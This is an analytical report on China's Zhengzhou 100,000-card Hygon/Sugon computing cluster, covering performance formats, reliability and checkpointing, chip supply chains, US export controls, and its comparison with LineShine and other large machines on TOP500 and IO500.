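Official totals for computing power add to the confusion over formats. 师 and 郭 cite a 2026 report that puts Henan province's total at 60 exaFLOPS. By Sugon's rating, the Zhengzhou cluster would account for 49 of those. That could be right, but the provincial total may predate the full machine or use another format. Li and colleagues note that Chinese statistics convert computing capacity into theoretical FP32 peaks, and the cluster's FP32 peak would be much lower than 49 exaFLOPS.

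### Why card counts mislead

The number of cards is a poor measure of a machine's speed unless the cards are similar. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, describe ORISE as having 7,086 nodes with four Hygon cards each. Its total of 28,344 cards is nearly as many as Zhengzhou had in February, but its theoretical peak is only 200 petaFLOPS (0.2 exaFLOPS) in FP64.

The April cluster had about twice as many cards as ORISE but nine times its peak speed, because each card was faster. Each ORISE card supplies about 7 teraFLOPS and has 16 gigabytes of memory, and Han and colleagues compare it to AMD's MI60, a card from 2018. A cluster of 60,000 ORISE cards would have reached only 0.42 exaFLOPS.

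Comparing peak speeds instead of card counts is still misleading if the speeds are for different precisions. Han and colleagues also used Tecorigin, a Chinese machine with 512 nodes of eight accelerators each. Its peak of 1.31 exaFLOPS is more than six times that of ORISE, with a seventh of the cards, but the Tecorigin figure is for FP16 and the ORISE figure is for FP64.

The same mix-up can affect a measured result. On ORISE, Han and colleagues ran a neural network that simulates how the steel in a nuclear reactor ages, and they reported 80 petaFLOPS, "40% of the system's peak FP64 performance". But their program calculated in a mixture of FP32 and FP16. A card like the MI60 is twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64, and four times as fast in FP16. The program therefore reached between 10% and 20% of the peak for the formats it used, which is still respectable for scientific work.

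### Why large clusters are hard to run

Li Bin told 智东西 that he had two worries about 100,000 cards: one weak part can slow the whole system, and more parts mean more faults. For example, if every card had a one in 100,000 chance of a brief delay in any given step, and all the cards had to finish a step before any could begin the next, a job on 1,000 cards would be delayed in about 1% of its steps. The share would rise to 45% on 60,000 cards and 63% on 100,000.

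Outright faults are a separate problem, and Li said a large machine's more complicated structure makes them worse. Li said Sugon responded by improving reliability at every level, from small components to circuit boards to whole systems. For 100,000 cards to run as long between faults as 10,000 do, each part has to fail a tenth as often.

Neither Sugon nor the node's operators have published a fault rate, but Meta published one for Llama 3. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is one interruption for every 50,700 hours of card time, or nearly six years for a single card.

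The following figures are an illustration of what the same rate would mean at other sizes, and not an estimate for Zhengzhou.

| Cards in one job | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 16,384 (Meta's run) | 3 hours |
| 60,000 | 51 minutes |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

Hygon's cards may fail more or less often than NVIDIA's. Immersion cooling should reduce failures because it keeps chips at a steady temperature and needs no fans, but a technician has to take a server out of its tank to repair it.

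Programs survive interruptions by saving their state at intervals, in what engineers call a checkpoint. After a fault they restart from the last one and repeat the work they lost. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste time on repetition. If a checkpoint takes $C$ minutes, the program saves every $T$ minutes, and faults come every $M$ minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

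$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a fault occurs, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2CM}$.

If each checkpoint takes one minute, a job with three hours between faults, as Meta had, should save every 19 minutes and would lose about 10% of its time. A 60,000-card job with 51 minutes between faults should save every ten minutes and would lose about 20%, not counting restart time. If faster storage cut each checkpoint to ten seconds, the loss on 60,000 cards would fall to about 8%. ParaStor's speed therefore matters a good deal for large jobs, even though storage adds nothing to the theoretical peak.

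Most of this trouble arises only when one tightly connected job uses the whole machine. If 60 separate jobs use 1,000 cards each, a fault still occurs somewhere every 51 minutes, but it stops only one of them. Chinese AI companies' training runs at Zhengzhou use about 10,000 cards, which puts them between these two cases.

Some single programs also avoid the problem by design. Han and colleagues divided their reactor steel into hundreds of thousands of small blocks that don't exchange data during the simulation. Each node takes a new block as soon as it finishes the last one, so a slow node delays little besides its own block. Going from 128 ORISE nodes to all 7,086, about 55 times as many, made the program 52 times as fast. Yang Chao's talk also lists an ocean model, whose parts are much more closely connected, that ran on more than 26,200 Hygon cards. Chinese programmers had experience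 with Hygon clusters of nearly ORISE's size before the Zhengzhou machine opened, although the full Zhengzhou machine has almost four times as many cards.

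## Company, licensing and trade records on the chips

A card's specifications list its speed but not its origin. One company designs an accelerator's circuits, another etches them onto silicon wafers, and others supply the memory and join the parts in one package. All of them rely on design software and machine tools, which often come from abroad. A card designed in China can therefore contain foreign memory.

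The usual descriptions of the Zhengzhou machine don't specify most of this. "Chinese-designed" refers only to the design, and "no US chips" would be true even if the memory came from South Korea and a factory in Taiwan made the processors.

Each server also needs ordinary processors, which run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators. Hygon makes both kinds of chip. Its processors have a documented American origin, but the origin of its accelerators is less certain.

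| Layer | Hygon's ordinary processors | BW1000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hygon's development of a licensed AMD design | Hygon's own, by its account; any AMD contribution is unproven |
| Instructions and software | x86, which Intel and AMD also use | Programs use HIP, an open AMD interface |
| Manufacture | Outside foundry, name unknown | Outside foundry, name unknown |
| Memory | Separate modules, maker unknown | HBM2e in the card's package, maker unknown |
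| Packaging | Contractors, in a supply chain Hygon calls domestic | The same |
| Design software | Some suppliers exposed to US controls | The same |

### AMD's licence and the ordinary processors

Hygon was founded in October 2014 and got its first processor design from AMD, the American chip company. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019), AMD entered a joint venture in 2016 with Tianjin Haiguang, as Hygon was then called. AMD licensed its x86 technology and designs for other parts of a processor chip in a deal worth $293 million. x86 is the set of basic instructions that Intel's and AMD's processors execute, and most server software depends on it.

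The venture had two operating companies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* reports that AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics and 30% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, and Tianjin Haiguang owned the rest of each. Hygon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), states that Haiguang Microelectronics designs processor cores and the Chengdu company designs and sells complete processors. AMD therefore owned most of the company that designed the cores.

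In June 2019 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Tom's Hardware that AMD was not licensing any more designs to the venture, which limited Hygon to Zen, AMD's 2017 processor design. Later that month the United States restricted exports to Hygon, and AMD ended its technical support, as Hygon disclosed in its stock market listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022). Hygon wrote that it had developed its later products alone and that nothing had yet stopped it from using the AMD technology it already had.

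The licence also lets AMD use whatever Hygon derives from the licensed designs, though Hygon thinks AMD is very unlikely to do so because the two companies' processors have since diverged.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the venture had given China technology useful for its supercomputers. AMD replied that it had acted openly and broken no US law, according to Computing's *AMD denies 'inappropriately' sharing chip technology with the Chinese firm*.

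According to heise's *Hygon C86-5G*, Hygon's improvements to the design let its current 64-core processor do 15% more work per clock tick, and the 128-core successor is expected to add another 17%. The combined gain of about 35% would bring Hygon roughly level with AMD's Zen 3, a design from 2020. AMD has sold 128-core processors based on Zen 5 since 2024.

Hygon's engineering since 2019 can fairly be called domestic, but it built on American technology. In 2022, the company still considered the possible loss of its licence from AMD a threat to its survival.

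### The accelerator's history

Permission to build an x86 processor doesn't include permission to copy a graphics processor, so claims about the accelerator need separate evidence. *海光信息（688041）*, a stockbroker's report (方, 董 and 方, 2025), dates the start of DCU design to 2018, two years after work on the processors began.

That date is hard to reconcile with an older account. *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* (Feldman, 2018) reports a November 2018 talk in which Qian Depei, chief scientist of China's supercomputing programme, described a Sugon prototype that already contained Hygon DCUs. The prototype had 512 nodes with one DCU each and a theoretical peak of 3.18 petaFLOPS, so each DCU supplied about 6 teraFLOPS. In 2017, Qian had announced a target of 15 teraFLOPS per DCU.

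A new accelerator usually takes two years or more to go from initial design to working silicon, so a card that was in a prototype by November 2018 is unlikely to have been designed from scratch that year. Hygon may have started earlier than the brokers believe or adapted an existing design, or the prototype may have used a stopgap card.

Some signs suggest that Hygon adapted an AMD design. Han and colleagues liken ORISE's DCUs to AMD's MI60 card, which came out in the same month as Qian's talk. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* also describes Hygon's software as compatible with ROCm, the collection of AMD software that includes HIP.

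However, compatibility is weak evidence about the circuits, because AMD publishes HIP as open source and any chip designer can write a compiler that translates HIP programs into a different chip's instructions. Hygon had a strong commercial reason to do so, since its customers could then reuse existing programs.

Hygon's annual report is more suggestive because it uses AMD's names for two parts of its chips, "Data Fabric" for the internal network and "Unified Memory Controller" for the circuit that manages memory. Hygon writes that its controller supports HBM, the stacked memory found on its accelerators. The DCU may therefore include parts of the design that AMD licensed for processors, although engineers often keep an old name after replacing the circuit.

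Hygon wrote in 2022 that AMD had licensed it technology for "high-end processors" (高端处理器). Its annual report uses that term for both the ordinary processors and the DCUs, so the wording also leaves unclear whether the licence covered the DCUs.

At least the early DCUs are probably based in part on AMD designs. How much of AMD's design remains in the BW1000 is unknown, since the card has about four times the peak FP64 performance of ORISE's cards and a different memory system. Engineers could find out by comparing the BW1000's machine instructions with AMD's, or by photographing the bare chip.

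In *Hygon Lays Out Ground-Breaking Plans For China's Domestic Tech Market*, Mujtaba reports that Hygon plans a network adapter and a switch named ScaleFabric, which is also the name of the network at Zhengzhou. The adapter carries 400 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.93 microseconds. Mujtaba expected production to begin in 2026 or 2027, so the cluster may have an earlier version.

The same plans include a new DCU that Hygon compares to NVIDIA's A100, a 2020 card with an FP16 peak of 312 teraFLOPS. Sugon's scaleX rating implies 488 teraFLOPS per card. If Hygon is comparing AI speed, that figure looks more like an eight-bit or sparse rating than a dense BF16 one.

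### Sugon's stake and the failed merger

Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder. Its stake rose from about a quarter of Hygon in early 2018 to 36.44% that December. It was 32.10% just before Hygon went public in August 2022, and the sale of new shares diluted it to 27.96%. The stake was the same in early 2025, according to *算力领跑，国产之光* (2025), another broker's report.

Sugon doesn't formally control Hygon. When Hygon went public, Sugon had nominated one of its eleven directors, and investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu together held 19.53% of Hygon before it issued the new shares. Hygon told investors that it had no controlling shareholder.

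Hygon and Sugon tried to merge in 2025. Hygon announced the plan on 26 May, when its shares stopped trading, and its board approved a proposal on 6 June. Hygon would have absorbed Sugon, issuing new shares to Sugon's shareholders in exchange for their existing ones. It dropped the plan on 9 December, citing the size of the deal, the number of parties and a large change in market conditions.

Hygon and Sugon still have close business ties. Hygon's biggest customer in 2025 was a related company that bought 8.15 billion yuan of its products, 56.68% of Hygon's total sales. Hygon withheld the name, but Sugon is the obvious candidate because it builds servers and owns more than a quarter of Hygon. Hygon attributed the jump in this customer's orders to purchases for a "special project" (特殊项目).

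The project could well be the Zhengzhou cluster, since Sugon brought the first 30,000 cards into service five weeks after the year ended. The amounts are compatible with this. If the whole sum had been spent on 100,000 accelerators, each would have cost about 81,500 yuan, or a little over $11,000. The price per card would be lower if the orders included ordinary processors, and some of the cards may have been ordered in other years. The sales are also consistent with Sugon building up a stock of cards before it doubled the cluster in ten weeks.

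### US export controls

The United States put both companies on its Entity List in June 2019. In the listing notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale computers. The bureau also said Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its machines.

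The bureau also listed Hygon and the two operating companies from AMD's joint venture, mainly because of Sugon's ownership. It wrongly called Sugon the "majority owner" of Hygon, when Sugon held 36.44% at the time. The Tianjin address in the notice is where Hygon is still registered, so the listed company is the same Hygon.

A listing restricts trade with a company by requiring a licence for anything subject to US export rules, which means American goods, software and technology, and foreign products with enough controlled American content. For Sugon and Hygon the bureau set a "presumption of denial", so it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. The National Law Review notes that the restriction applies to sellers anywhere in the world, including those that re-export American goods from other countries.

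The 2019 listing left a large gap, because a foreign factory could use American machines to make a chip for a listed company and the chip might not be subject to US rules. In October 2022 the bureau closed most of this gap for Sugon, Hygon and 26 other organisations by extending its rules to foreign products that depend on American technology or equipment. Since then, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea has generally needed a US licence to make advanced chips for Hygon. The October 2022 rules also restricted China's purchases of the most advanced AI chips and of chipmaking equipment.

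In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. In January 2025 it told foundries to treat chips made with advanced processes as restricted AI chips unless approved designers or packaging companies could show otherwise. This rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips through front companies.

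In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful card than earlier rules had allowed. The change does little for Sugon, which needs a licence for all American goods. In April 2026 Hygon still named its place on the Entity List as a reason suppliers might stop working with it.

### Foundry, memory and packaging

Hygon says it designs its processors and DCUs in-house and pays other companies to manufacture, package and test them. It hasn't publicly named its main suppliers, and its annual report lists the five largest, which account for 53% of purchases, only by rank. It is therefore unclear which foundry makes the BW1000.

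SMIC, China's leading foundry, is the most likely manufacturer of Hygon's chips, because the 2022 rule shut Hygon out of advanced foundries abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, depends on SMIC's 7-nanometre process. This shows that SMIC makes AI chips for companies other than Huawei, but not that it makes Hygon's. Hygon could use a different process, or still have wafers it bought before the rules tightened.

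SMIC's supply chain isn't entirely Chinese. It etches its 7-nanometre chips with older types of lithography machine, some of them from the Dutch company ASML. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that one ASML model suited to this work was still legal to sell to China. Design software is another weak point. When Hygon went public, it had not renewed contracts with some of its suppliers and warned that switching to new ones would be expensive.

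Packaging appears to be the most domestic of the outsourced steps. Hygon reports that it has built a complete Chinese supply chain for packaging, although a capacity shortage at its contractors raised its costs in 2025.

The maker of the BW1000's memory, which Fan and colleagues identify as HBM2e, is also unknown. The card's 64 gigabytes would most commonly be arranged as four stacks of 16. Each stack would then have to supply 450 gigabytes per second to reach the card's bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, about 10% more than the 410 gigabytes per second in the HBM2e standard. At least one South Korean manufacturer, SK Hynix, has sold HBM2e that fast, but the calculation is too rough to identify a supplier.

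The cards that Sugon installed first are less likely to contain Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had not yet shipped much of it. They estimate that China had obtained far more from abroad, 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the memory rule and its enforcement.

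That rule sets a limit of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack's area. An HBM2e stack of about 110 square millimetres supplies nearly 4, so the rule covers the BW1000's memory, although Patel and colleagues describe it as covering memory "more advanced than HBM2E". Hygon could have bought the memory before the restrictions, obtained it through intermediaries, or found a Chinese source sooner than analysts expected. No public evidence strongly favours any one of these explanations.

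Hygon's accounts show stockpiling. Its advance payments to suppliers more than doubled in 2025, which it attributed to long delivery times and strategic reserves. At the end of the year it had 6.4 billion yuan of inventory, more than its cost of sales for the year. Rising prices for raw materials and memory also made each chip more expensive to produce. A company with large stocks and rising production costs can supply one very large machine quickly but may not be able to do so every year.

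### What the Huawei studies found

Analysts know much more about Huawei's Ascend accelerators than about Hygon's, and their work shows what a study of Hygon could find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Ascend 910, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made from 2019, with its successor, the 910B. Huawei had to move production to SMIC after the United States cut it off from foreign foundries in 2020.

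CSET worked from technical documents for both chips and for more than 20 servers that contained them. The theoretical FP16 peak rose from 320 to 400 teraFLOPS. Of the extra 80 teraFLOPS, 40 came from a faster clock, 20 from added circuits, and 20 from a change in which operations Huawei counted, so the real improvement was 60.

The documents also pointed to limited production at SMIC. The 910 had 30 to 32 active cores and the 910B only 20 to 25. Either many of SMIC's chips had faulty cores that Huawei switched off, or Huawei had made the chip smaller to fit more of them on each wafer.

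Large chips suffer most from an immature process, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has $D$ defects per square centimetre and a chip has an area of $A$ square centimetres, the share of chips without a defect is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Huawei's 910C uses two chips of about 665 square millimetres each, while the later Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. It thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller chips because of yield. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of the larger chips and 30% of the smaller ones would have no defects.

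None of these figures applies to Hygon, whose chip may be smaller, use another process or come from another foundry. But the same method would work well if Hygon published the number of active cores and the clock speed for each version of the BW1000. Analysts could then check the chip's peak speed and look for the same signs of low yield.

### China's order for domestic chips

Chinese policy also pushes buyers towards companies like Hygon. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

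The order can't explain the choice of chips at Zhengzhou. Sugon had finished developing the machine in 2024, and being on the Entity List already made it almost impossible for the company to buy American accelerators legally. The order matters more for later clusters, because it guarantees Chinese chip designers sales even if their cards are slower or more expensive than NVIDIA's. Growth in the number of domestic clusters is therefore weak evidence that the chips can compete in an open market.

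### Did the controls fail?

The cluster can be read as a sign that the controls failed. The United States listed Sugon in 2019 partly because of its role in exascale computing. Seven years later, Sugon had completed a machine with a theoretical FP64 peak of 3 exaFLOPS, using accelerators from a company on the same list. Hygon's yearly revenue had meanwhile grown 38-fold, from 379 million yuan to 14.4 billion. The controls may even have helped Hygon by driving away its American competitors.

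On the other reading, the controls held China to older technology and smaller volumes. CSET concludes that the controls "almost certainly slowed" Huawei, which needed at least two years to redesign its chip for SMIC, and the new chip was little faster. Hygon lost AMD's help after one generation, and the BW1000 uses an older kind of memory than NVIDIA put in the H100 in 2022. Patel and colleagues predicted that a shortage of HBM would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026.

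The first reading is right about whether the controls could stop a machine like this one. But the cluster is poor evidence about volume, because even 100,000 cards need only a small part of China's supplies. With four stacks of memory each, they would use 400,000 stacks, or about 3% of the 13 million that Patel and colleagues estimate China had obtained. If SMIC made the chips and got only 20 good ones from each wafer, 100,000 chips would take 5,000 wafers. That is about three and a half days of output at the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues give for SMIC by the end of 2025, 45,000 wafers a month. If each card had two chips, it would take about a week.

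The delay is also hard to attribute to the controls alone. China originally aimed to have an exascale computer in 2020. Feldman already doubted that date in November 2018, seven months before the listing, and Qian admitted that the country was behind in chip manufacturing and packaging.

The most useful new evidence would come from taking a BW1000 apart. A laboratory could measure the circuits to identify the manufacturing process, and markings on the chips might show who made the processor and memory, and when. If SMIC had made the processor and CXMT the memory, the controls would have failed in the way that matters most, since China could keep building such cards without foreign parts. TSMC silicon or Samsung memory made after the relevant bans would suggest poor enforcement, while older parts would mean Hygon was using up a stockpile.

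Knowing Hygon's yearly output of DCUs would help almost as much, but its accounts combine them with its ordinary processors. Until Hygon reports them separately, the second 100,000-card system is the best available test of whether chips are in short supply. If Sugon completes it soon with newer memory, and Hygon's other customers also get the cards they order, a shortage is unlikely. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because Sugon and its partner are still deciding what kind of machine to build.

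## Ranked benchmarks and other large machines

The full Zhengzhou machine has a calculated FP64 peak of 3 exaFLOPS. Supercomputer centres usually run a standard test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), to find out how close a machine comes to its peak in practice. Many then send the result to TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November.

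### What HPL measures

HPL solves $n$ linear equations with $n$ unknowns, using the elimination method taught in schools. For example, with $2x + y = 5$ and $4x + 5y = 13$, subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves $3y = 3$, so $y = 1$ and $x = 2$.

With $n$ equations, removing one unknown from all the others takes a multiplication and a subtraction for each of about $n^2$ coefficients, or $2n^2$ operations. Removing the next takes about $2(n-1)^2$, and so on down to the last. The total is close to $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$, so a run that takes $t$ seconds has a speed of

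$$R \approx \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3}{t}.$$

Each centre chooses its own $n$, runs the test itself and submits the result. The results are therefore not independently measured, but every centre does the same calculation, and the program checks its solution by putting it back into the equations.

For the benchmark, LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the current list, solved a system of 37,647,359 equations. At its measured speed of 2.198 exaFLOPS, that takes about four and a half hours. The coefficients alone fill 11.3 petabytes, most of the machine's memory.

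A run of that size does about 25 million operations for every coefficient, so a well-written program can keep the arithmetic units busy even if the memory is slow. A good HPL score therefore depends on FP64 circuits and a machine that can run for hours without a fault. The benchmark barely tests memory bandwidth, and it doesn't test storage or the short number formats used in AI.

Two companion tests fill some of these gaps. HPCG also solves linear equations, but each equation involves only a few unknowns, as in a simulation where each point interacts only with its neighbours. The computer does few operations on each number it fetches from memory, so the score depends largely on memory bandwidth. HPL-MxP lets a machine do most of the elimination in a lower-precision format and then correct the answer to FP64 accuracy. Its score uses the same operation count as ordinary HPL.

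Machines can compare very differently on HPL and HPCG. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), Japan's Fugaku scored 16.0 petaFLOPS, almost as much as the American El Capitan's 17.4, although El Capitan is four times as fast in HPL. LineShine came first with 22.0 petaFLOPS, which is less than 1% of its theoretical peak.

### The 2026 lists

The Zhengzhou machine isn't among the ten leading systems in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The tenth-place system scored 0.435 exaFLOPS, about a quarter of the theoretical peak of the 60,000 cards installed by April. A run on all of the cards would almost certainly have beaten that score, so probably nobody submitted one.

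In November, TOP500 (2026) reported the same top ten and added that "no other big system from China" had appeared. A result from a small part of the machine could still be lower on the list, but it would reveal little about the whole.

Systems in the June top ten reached between 51% of their peak speed (Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago) and 82% (Fugaku). At those percentages, the full Zhengzhou machine would have reached roughly 1.5 to 2.5 exaFLOPS, placing it between third and first. It would have needed 73% to overtake LineShine. This estimate assumes that all 100,000 cards are BW1000s and that they can run HPL at a normal share of their listed speed, which no published test shows.

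### Why Chinese centres stopped submitting

Sources disagree about when Chinese centres withdrew. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates China's last Linpack submission to 2019, whereas Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) describes a return after three years. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a supercomputing specialist's account of the June conference in Hamburg, counts from 2016. The dates probably differ because some sources count only new flagship machines and others count any entry from China.

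The best-documented reason is fear of American sanctions. James Lin, a deputy director of the computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed the Hamburg audience that Chinese entries on the TOP500 matched institutions on the US Entity List. Lockwood concluded that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist". Officials would have noticed the largest centres anyway, so the match doesn't prove that a high rank caused the sanctions. But a centre that still wanted American processors had good reason to keep quiet about its machines.

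State funding may also matter. Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack test and helps compile the list, told the New York Times that LineShine's designers felt free to submit because the government hadn't paid for the machine. Lockwood doubted this because nobody at the conference named another sponsor, and had also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. Under either account, a large state project seems to need official approval or a way to claim that it is private. The science ministry and Henan province helped build the Zhengzhou site, so its operators would have a harder time making that claim.

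The sanctions argument is weaker for Zhengzhou because Sugon and Hygon are already on the Entity List, though they could still want to protect their suppliers. In its July announcement, as 陈 reported it, Sugon argued that large computing centres should be judged less by size and performance contests and more by how well applications run. That is a reasonable view, although Sugon also advertised two first places in a storage ranking in the same announcement.

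Sugon may well have an HPL result that it hasn't published. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) notes that Chinese national laboratories boycott the Top500 list even if they run HPL while checking a new machine. One American centre, at the University of Illinois, does the same, so a machine's absence from the list isn't evidence that it is slow or fictitious.

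### LineShine, the Chinese machine that entered

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has no accelerator cards. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes it as built entirely from LX2 processors, which use the Arm instruction set found in most phones. Each processor has 304 cores, and each core has its own circuits for multiplying matrices, which most large machines use accelerators for.

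Each LX2 processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. Programs have to keep the data they are using in the fast memory. Each node has two processors, and a Chinese-designed network called LingQi connects 22,680 nodes.

Peak FP64 performance is 60.3 teraFLOPS per processor, twice that of a BW1000 card, and about 2.7 exaFLOPS for the whole machine. Dongarra reports that the HPL run reached roughly 80% of the machine's peak and used 40 to 42 megawatts.

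Lockwood attributes this high share of peak partly to the all-processor design, because the program doesn't have to copy data between a processor and a separate card. That can't be the whole explanation, since Germany's JUPITER uses NVIDIA accelerators and reaches 82%.

LineShine's design is less impressive for AI. On HPL-MxP, LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOPS, 3.6 times its HPL speed. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOPS, 9.2 times its HPL speed. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that LineShine sustained 1.54 exaFLOPS in BF16, about 15% of its peak in that format, while training a model to compress satellite images.

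### What the LineShine entry lets outsiders check

Before June, LineShine's performance was unconfirmed, much as Zhengzhou's is now. Jon Peddie Research had treated its 2 exaFLOPS as a claim that needed confirmation, and Tom's Hardware had calculated a theoretical peak of 2.47 exaFLOPS from 40,960 processors. The June entry gave a measured speed and listed 13,789,440 cores, which corrected the processor count to 45,360.

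Anyone can now check the peak. Lockwood worked out that each core does 128 operations per clock tick, so at the listed 1.55 GHz the result is

$$304 \times 128 \times 1.55 \times 10^{9} = 60.3 \text{ teraFLOPS}$$

per processor, and multiplying by 45,360 gives the 2.736 exaFLOPS on the list. For the BW1000 there is only the final figure of 30 teraFLOPS, without the clock speed or the number of arithmetic units behind it.

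TOP500 also lists LineShine's compiler, mathematics library and communication software, along with a power reading of 42.2 megawatts. The reading is at level 1, the least strict of three levels, which lets a centre measure part of a machine and scale up the result. Even so, it is far more precise than the range of 35 to 156 megawatts estimated for Zhengzhou from the cooling figures.

HPL normally can't resume after a fault, so LineShine's processors had to work together without interruption for about four and a half hours, or 204,000 processor-hours. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a job of that size would be interrupted about four times. The Shenzhen team may have needed several attempts, and processors may fail less often than GPUs. But the run shows that the whole machine can work on one problem, and no comparable result exists for all 100,000 cards at Zhengzhou.

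Dongarra notes that the LX2's manufacturer and production process are still undisclosed, so a listing for Zhengzhou probably wouldn't reveal who makes Hygon's chips either. Dongarra's report also has some slips. It gives the fast memory per processor as 32 gigabytes in one place and 64 in another, apparently because 64 is the figure for a node. It also lists a peak speed for INT8, although Lockwood writes that LineShine has no 8-bit support.

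LineShine is open to some outside users. Lockwood spoke to a researcher from outside China who was already running programs on it and found it productive. Such accounts are at least as useful as a ranking, because a centre can tune a machine for one well-known benchmark.

### ParaStor and the storage ranking

The Zhengzhou system's storage may have a ranked result. In June, Sugon's ParaStor F9000 took first place on two lists from IO500, a project that ranks storage systems twice a year.

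The test measures how fast a system moves data and how fast it handles metadata operations such as creating, finding and deleting files. IO500 (2026) explains that some runs let the operators choose the most favourable settings, while others impose awkward ones. The committee added small random reads this year because AI programs often make them. The final score is the geometric mean of the bandwidth and metadata results.

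Research and production systems have separate lists. To qualify for a production list, a system has to be in real use and protect its data against failures. ParaStor's entry splits data into fourteen pieces and adds two redundant ones, according to Lockwood, so the data survives the loss of any two. Each storage controller has twelve drives and four scaleFabric connections of 400 gigabits per second.

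Sugon (2026) announced first place on the main production list and on the 10-node production list, for which exactly ten computers send requests to the storage. 陆, 郭 and colleagues (2024), in *面向高速硬件的高性能文件系统*, point out that those ten computers can easily become the bottleneck. The 10-node result is therefore a poor guide to how the storage performs when thousands of servers save their work at once.

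Sugon's headline that it "tops the IO500" is overstated. Huawei (2026) reported that its storage at Peng Cheng Cloud Brain III, another Chinese system, led both the full list and the research list, with a score 2.8 times the previous record.

The ranked ParaStor system was probably the one in Zhengzhou. *从“容器”到“引擎”* (陶, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that the system had run for over a year in the core node's cluster of tens of thousands of cards. The July announcement also presents the ranking as an achievement of Sugon 8000's storage. But Sugon did not name a site in its own statement on the IO500.

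The dates are also hard to reconcile. 赵 (2026), in *国产存储系统，斩获IO500双料冠军*, reports that ParaStor had been in production use since the core node project began in February, but also that it had run stably for more than a year. The node had been in trial operation for only four and a half months when the list came out. Sugon may have counted private use before the trial, or time on another cluster.

If the Zhengzhou system did earn the ranking, that is good evidence of fast storage, which reduces the time large jobs lose to checkpoints. But Sugon's statement includes no score, so the ranking can't be converted into a checkpoint time.

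### How the order changes between machines

Three American machines in the table belong to the US Energy Department: El Capitan in California, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Argonne also plans a fourth, Solstice. xAI's Colossus and Microsoft's Eagle are company clusters. The table lists Colossus at its original size of 100,000 cards, assumed here to be H100s.

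The measured speeds and power readings come from TOP500. Most of the 16-bit peaks are the number of cards multiplied by the maker's rating for dense matrices. All speeds are in exaFLOPS, and an empty cell means no usable figure is available.

| Machine | Cards | FP64 peak | Measured FP64 | 16-bit peak | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou, full size | 100,000 | 3.0 | | 20–49 | |
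| LineShine | none (45,360 processors) | 2.74 | 2.20 | 11 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | about 45,000 | 2.82 | 1.81 | 44 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | about 38,400 | 2.06 | 1.35 | 15 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | about 63,700 | 1.98 | 1.01 | | 38.7 |
| Solstice, planned | 100,000 | | | about 250 | |
| Colossus, 2024 size | 100,000 | about 5.9 | | 99 | |
| Eagle | 14,400 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 14 | |

LineShine ranks first in measured FP64 speed but last in 16-bit peak. Its processors are only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, compared with about sixteen times for El Capitan and Eagle. Eagle therefore has a higher 16-bit peak than LineShine, despite having a quarter of its HPL speed.

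Zhengzhou has the second-highest FP64 peak in the table, due more to the number of its cards than to the speed of each one. El Capitan nearly matches that peak with fewer than half as many cards, and may also match Zhengzhou's 16-bit speed. Colossus has the same number of cards as Zhengzhou but about twice its FP64 peak and between two and five times its 16-bit peak.

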